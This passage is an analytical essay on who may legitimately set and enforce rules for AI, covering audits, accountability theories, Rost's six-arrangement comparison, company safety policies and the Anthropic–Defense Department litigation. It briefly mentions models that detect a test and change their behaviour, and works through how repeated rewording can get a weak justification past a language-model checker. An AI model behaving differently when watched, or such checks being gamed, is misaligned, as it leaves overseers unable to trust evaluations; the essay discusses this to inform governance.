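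Suppose the provider then changes a filter and the bank's software receives an unfamiliar code. The software could hold back refusals, send those cases to loan officers and run the fixed set of test applications overnight. If the bank had ignored the code for 12 working days, it would have 9,600 decisions from a configuration that nobody had audited, but it could use the code to find them all. The provider could lie about the code, so the bank's auditor would still need to test the service from time to time. The bank's contract should also require the provider to keep the previous version available until the new one has passed.

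## What gives anyone the right to set and enforce these rules?

An audit can show that a provider followed the rules, but not that anyone had the right to set them. Someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals a lender may make, which requests a model should turn down, and when a model is too dangerous to sell. These are partly questions of value, and people who disagree about the answers will want to know why one body's decision should bind them.

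Opacity makes this question more pressing. If a loan officer used a published points table, a refused applicant could add up her own points. She can't check a model's decision that way, and neither can the bank, so she has to rely on whoever approved the model, tested it and hears complaints about it. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that when nobody can explain a model, legitimacy has to come from documented choices, clear responsibility, audits, appeals and redress. Regulators have long approved medicines without fully understanding how they work, relying on trials, monitoring after sale and compensation. Tran adds that whoever designs such procedures also decides who must disclose what to whom, so the procedures can also keep information from people.

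### What legitimacy requires

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from a mandate from the people affected, usually given through elections. Output legitimacy comes from solving people's problems. Vivien Schmidt (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including its openness and fairness. She argues that a good process can't make up for a missing mandate or poor results, but a bad process can discredit even a clear mandate and good results.

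Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a company and a court. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, the forum must be able to question the actor and demand a justification, and the actor must face consequences if the forum is not satisfied. A provider that publishes a safety report nobody can question has met only the first of these conditions.

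The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more demanding standard, non-domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life as they please, even if they never do. In his best-known example, a kind master still dominates his slave. By this standard, even a responsible provider dominates loan applicants if it can change the model behind a million loan decisions and they have no effective way to challenge what it does.

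### Rost's comparison of six arrangements

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turns these ideas into six questions:

- Legitimacy: do the decision-makers give public reasons that those bound by the decisions could reasonably accept?
- Accountability: do Bovens's three conditions hold?
- Corrigibility: can someone outside correct, restrict or stop the AI system?
- Non-domination: can affected people effectively contest decisions?
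- Subsidiarity: does authority lie at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
- Institutional resilience: does the arrangement keep working when part of it fails?

Rost applies them to six arrangements, rating each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The columns run roughly from the least to the most capable AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is included because people often propose it as a model for regulating AI.

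| Question | Sentencing software in US courts | FDA rules for AI medical devices | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
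| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The FDA does well because it can recall devices and hold manufacturers to account, although staff cuts of about 15 per cent have made it less resilient. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because it can't compel a company to hand over, change or delay a model. The institute was not created by statute, and ministers changed its mandate twice in 15 months.

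Rost's main claim is that disclosure stops working as AI systems outgrow their overseers, because the kind of opacity changes.

| Opacity | Source | Example | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps an understandable tool secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much for the regulator to review | More than 1,250 authorised AI medical devices | Partly |
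| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal principles into technical specifications | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Inspectors have no reliable way to verify the facts | Nuclear-style inspection applied to AI | No |
| Adversarial | The model detects a test and changes its behaviour | UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | A company writes, runs and interprets its own evaluation | Voluntary commitments | No |

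On this view, disclosure can govern a system only if neither the system nor its maker adapts to oversight, however capable the system is. Rost predicts that disclosure will still work for a powerful but passive program, such as one that predicts how proteins fold, but not for a weaker system that responds strategically.

The claim seems too strong. An auditor who has a model's weights may still not know how it behaves outside tests, but disclosed records of real use would give her direct evidence. Self-referential opacity exists because there is no outside overseer, and a legislature can create one. A safer conclusion is that disclosure is not enough unless someone has the power to ask for more information and act on it.

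Rost also finds that legitimacy and non-domination are strained more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and non-domination in five, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience. This may be because people must understand a decision before they can accept or contest it, whereas a regulator can shut a system down without understanding it. But the difference is small, and Rost accepts that another analyst might rate the EU's resilience as strained, which would give resilience the same count as legitimacy.

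The paper has other weaknesses, most of which Rost acknowledges. One person designed the framework, chose the cases and gave all 36 ratings. The weakest institutions also oversee the most capable models, so the sample can't show whether capability or poor design causes the strain. The FDA oversees more sophisticated technology than the courts' sentencing software, yet it has one strained rating and the courts have three. Rost says that without the voluntary commitments, the cases would not support even a hypothesis that strain rises with capability. The corrigibility ratings are also hard to reconcile. The voluntary commitments get credit because companies can correct their own models, but the UK institute, which tests models from the same companies, gets none. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for independent raters to test.

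### Companies as rule-makers

AI companies write two kinds of rules. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave, including whose instructions take priority and what it should refuse. Safety frameworks set the level of dangerous ability at which the company will add safeguards or withhold a model.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies set and enforce these rules. They know their models best, they can revise a rule in days, and publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them. Rost notes that the leading companies have built more safety testing than any law required. A business that dislikes a provider's rules can also buy from someone else. But a loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's model provider and may not know who it is.

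Companies lack a mandate from the people their rules affect. Rost gives the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company changed in May 2025. Critics said the change weakened several of the company's promises, but no outside body could make Anthropic justify it. Rost also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that company policies had no common threshold for a dangerous ability. If one company loosens its rules, its rivals have a reason to follow.

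California's SB 53 has partly changed this. A large developer that materially alters its framework must now publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, and the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. In Bovens's terms, the law provides information and a possible consequence, but still no forum that can question whether the threshold was sensible.

### Experts and private regulators

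Expert bodies can question a threshold, but they may come to see the problem as the industry does. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want, because a few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule while millions of people each lose too little to fight it. Capture can happen without bribery, because even a conscientious official will hear mostly the provider's side if only the provider's employees can explain how a filter works.

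The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models shows how difficult it is to get expertise without favouring industry. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which began in autumn 2024 and took in comments from hundreds of organisations. Model providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Rost cites criticism that the process privileged industry over civil society. The drafters needed to know what was technically feasible, and the result did not suit every company, since Meta refused to sign it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a proposal was changed because it was unworkable or because it was expensive. Publishing the reasons for each major change between drafts would have helped.

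Technical standards raise a similar problem but get less public attention. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are turning the AI Act's requirements, such as human oversight, into technical specifications. A bank that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so an engineering committee may in practice decide how much human oversight a loan decision gets.

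Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a larger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to find ways of achieving them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to develop better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. In a voluntary version that Dean Ball proposed in 2025, developers certified by a licensed body would gain protection from some lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to join, but it would remove one of the few ways victims can contest what a company did.

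The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies, which investors and regulators relied on to judge the safety of bonds, competed for business from the banks that issued them. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check regulators' results, which is feasible for something like lending errors but much harder for rare catastrophes, because a lax regulator and a strict one could have identical records until a catastrophe occurs.

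### Elected governments and their successors

An elected government has the strongest mandate of the three, but it may use its power over models for political ends, and the next government inherits whatever controls it builds. Executive Order 14319, for example, makes ideological neutrality a condition of federal purchases and lets the administration in office judge what counts as neutral.

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models that inheritance mathematically. Lawmakers first set safeguards. Agencies under pressure to save money then automate their work, adding checks that pass or flag each proposed action. Finally, a democratic or autocratic successor takes over. Because the law is unclear about many actions, the checks need stable criteria, which an autocratic successor can study to learn what gets through.

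Suppose an agency uses a language model to check whether officials have properly justified each investigation of a bank. An official who wants to harass a political opponent's bank drafts a weak justification, and the checker flags it. If each reworded draft independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 drafts passes is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent

If the agency allowed only three attempts, the chance would be about 14 per cent. Human reviewers can also make mistakes, but they may remember the earlier drafts, disagree with one another or talk to a journalist.

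Peterson finds that once the checks deter blatant violations, making them more standardised and auditable can increase the risk of abuse, because the checks become easier to learn. A later democratic government may also struggle to dismantle a system its agencies have come to depend on. These results come from a model, so they show that the danger is possible but not how common it is among real governments. Peterson does not oppose auditing, but recommends judging a safeguard partly by what a hostile successor could do with it.

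### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute over military use of Claude has tested how far a government may go when a company refuses its terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's contracts for defence work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the Defense Department used the model nor block a use. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

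On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

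The government has a serious argument that a commander cannot let an unelected supplier such as Anthropic decide which lawful operations to support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. If the department had simply accepted that offer, there would have been little to object to. It is harder to say whether the department could also punish the company.

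Two courts have given different answers, under different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's only written justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, completed after two of them. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work.

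That fear is hard to answer because no inspection of the weights could rule out hidden behaviour, but this is true of every company's model. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor into deployed systems and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company. If officials can exclude a supplier because they distrust it and nobody can fully inspect its model, they have very wide discretion over which companies to exclude.

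On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal against the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

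Congress is the obvious body to decide how much autonomy a weapon should have and how far AI may analyse Americans' data. Neither court can decide these questions, and a clause that allows all lawful uses protects people only as well as the law does.

### Reasons, appeals and public participation

Because the government had to put its reasons on record, Judge Lin could compare them with its conduct. The memorandum described the company as one that might sabotage its own model, yet the department had kept negotiating a contract with it after taking action against it. Requiring reasons before a decision takes effect gives officials a chance to notice such contradictions themselves. The statement of reasons for a rule about models should include the evidence, the alternatives considered and who was consulted, with secrets removed only where necessary.

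A right to contest a decision helps only if people can use it. Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but Rost notes that its scope and enforceability remain unclear. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused claimants of fraud. Claimants could appeal, but many did not see the accusation in time, partly because the agency had sent notices to online accounts they no longer checked. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93 per cent were wrong. A bank could reduce the risk of such errors going uncorrected by looking for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds. If one applicant with several jobs got a faulty decision corrected, all the others in the same position could then have theirs corrected too.

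Public participation could supply some of the mandate that companies lack. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They trained one model on the resulting rules and another on rules written by Anthropic. The two performed about equally well at language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories. But Anthropic helped to run the experiment, the participants came from one country, and nothing obliged the company to use their rules in its products.

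A larger difficulty is that a general-purpose model affects too many people in too many ways. The Living Library's *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* summarises a paper in which Harini Suresh and colleagues argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for universal use. They propose adding a layer between the model and its applications, where people in one field, such as finance or journalism, develop shared norms and technical tools. For example, borrowers' groups and lenders could agree on a set of test loan applications that every bank could use, including some from people with several part-time jobs. The paper illustrates the idea with three case studies, one in financial services. Participants would still need a guarantee that someone will act on what they decide.

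### Separating the rule-maker, the auditor and the enforcer

If one body writes a rule, judges whether others follow it and punishes those who don't, it has little reason to admit that the rule is bad. Splitting these jobs among separate bodies gives each one a reason to expose the others' mistakes.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety policy | The company | The company | Nobody outside |
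| Illinois, from 2028 | The company, in a framework the statute requires | An auditor the company chooses | The attorney general, through the courts |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | The company, guided by the AI Act and the Code | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice |
| Supply chain designation of Anthropic | Congress, in general terms | The Defense Department | The Defense Department, subject to the courts |

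Until 2010, one American agency both collected billions of dollars in revenue from offshore oil companies and regulated their safety. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight, and the government split the agency into three. The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that separating the two jobs makes drilling safer.

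Separating authority can also leave gaps. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the attorneys general can enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws, and that individuals cannot sue under them. People harmed by a violation therefore depend on an attorney general to enforce these laws. Requiring attorneys general to answer serious complaints in writing would at least force them to explain any failure to act. Dividing authority also makes it easier for each body to blame another, so a law should name one body that must act when the others disagree.

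### Do competence and speed matter more?

Some people doubt that all this procedure is worth the time it takes. Nicholas Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American administrative law already has too much procedure, that well-funded interests use it to block useful rules, and that people also judge a government by whether it is capable and prompt. The argument is especially strong for AI, because a provider may replace a model before a consultation on it has finished. A small expert agency that can act within days might protect the public much better than a slow one that holds faultless hearings.

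Central banks are probably the best example in favour of this view. Unelected economists set interest rates, and most democracies accept it. But legislatures usually define the central bank's task, and anyone can look up the inflation rate. There is no comparable figure for the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. When results are this hard to measure, outsiders need published reasons, independent checks and a record of past decisions to judge whether a regulator is competent.

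Fair procedure can also improve compliance. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that those who thought the police and courts acted fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, which made them more likely to obey the law. He studied individuals, so the finding may not apply to AI companies with large legal departments. It also concerns whether people think procedures are fair, and a skilled organisation can make unfair procedures look fair.

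The two sides are closest on emergencies, where both could accept an immediate suspension that lapses unless officials soon justify it. They disagree about who decides that an emergency exists. Judge Lin found no urgency that justified acting against Anthropic without a hearing. In April, however, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, because it was reluctant to manage the department's supply of AI during an active military conflict. Bagley's criticism is a good reason to remove steps that only cause delay, but reviewing emergency decisions afterward causes very little delay.

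### State, federal or international authority

Even a legitimate body may be the wrong one to decide. Companies find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere, so a California law can affect people in Texas who had no vote on it. According to MultiState, OpenAI supports basing a de facto national standard on the template the three state laws share, which it calls "reverse federalism". Supporters can reply that the states acted because Congress didn't, and that Congress can still replace their laws.

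Congress has considered doing so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which one safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft that Stan described would also override state laws, but would at least replace them with federal safety rules. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to pass anything substantial before November's elections. A national rule has a broader mandate than a state one and suits models sold nationwide. But if Congress overrides state laws without replacing their protections, it removes a check on companies and leaves their own policies to fill the gap.

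The European Union depends on national authorities to enforce much of its law. Rost reports that by early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both authorities the AI Act requires. The EU also influences companies whose home governments object to its rules and whose customers outside the EU cannot vote in its elections.

An international body could in theory represent everyone affected, but the IAEA's record suggests its power would be limited. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and enforcement depends on the Security Council, where five nuclear powers have vetoes. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and test for traces of uranium. AI inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but Rost is right that they have no comparable way to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

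Under subsidiarity, the principle of leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them, different authorities could set the rules for different parts of the problem. A city can decide whether its housing office may use a model to rank applicants, and a national financial regulator can set rules for loan decisions. But both can do little about a dangerous model whose weights someone has published abroad. Dealing with that requires agreement between the countries where companies train such models, currently mainly the United States and China.
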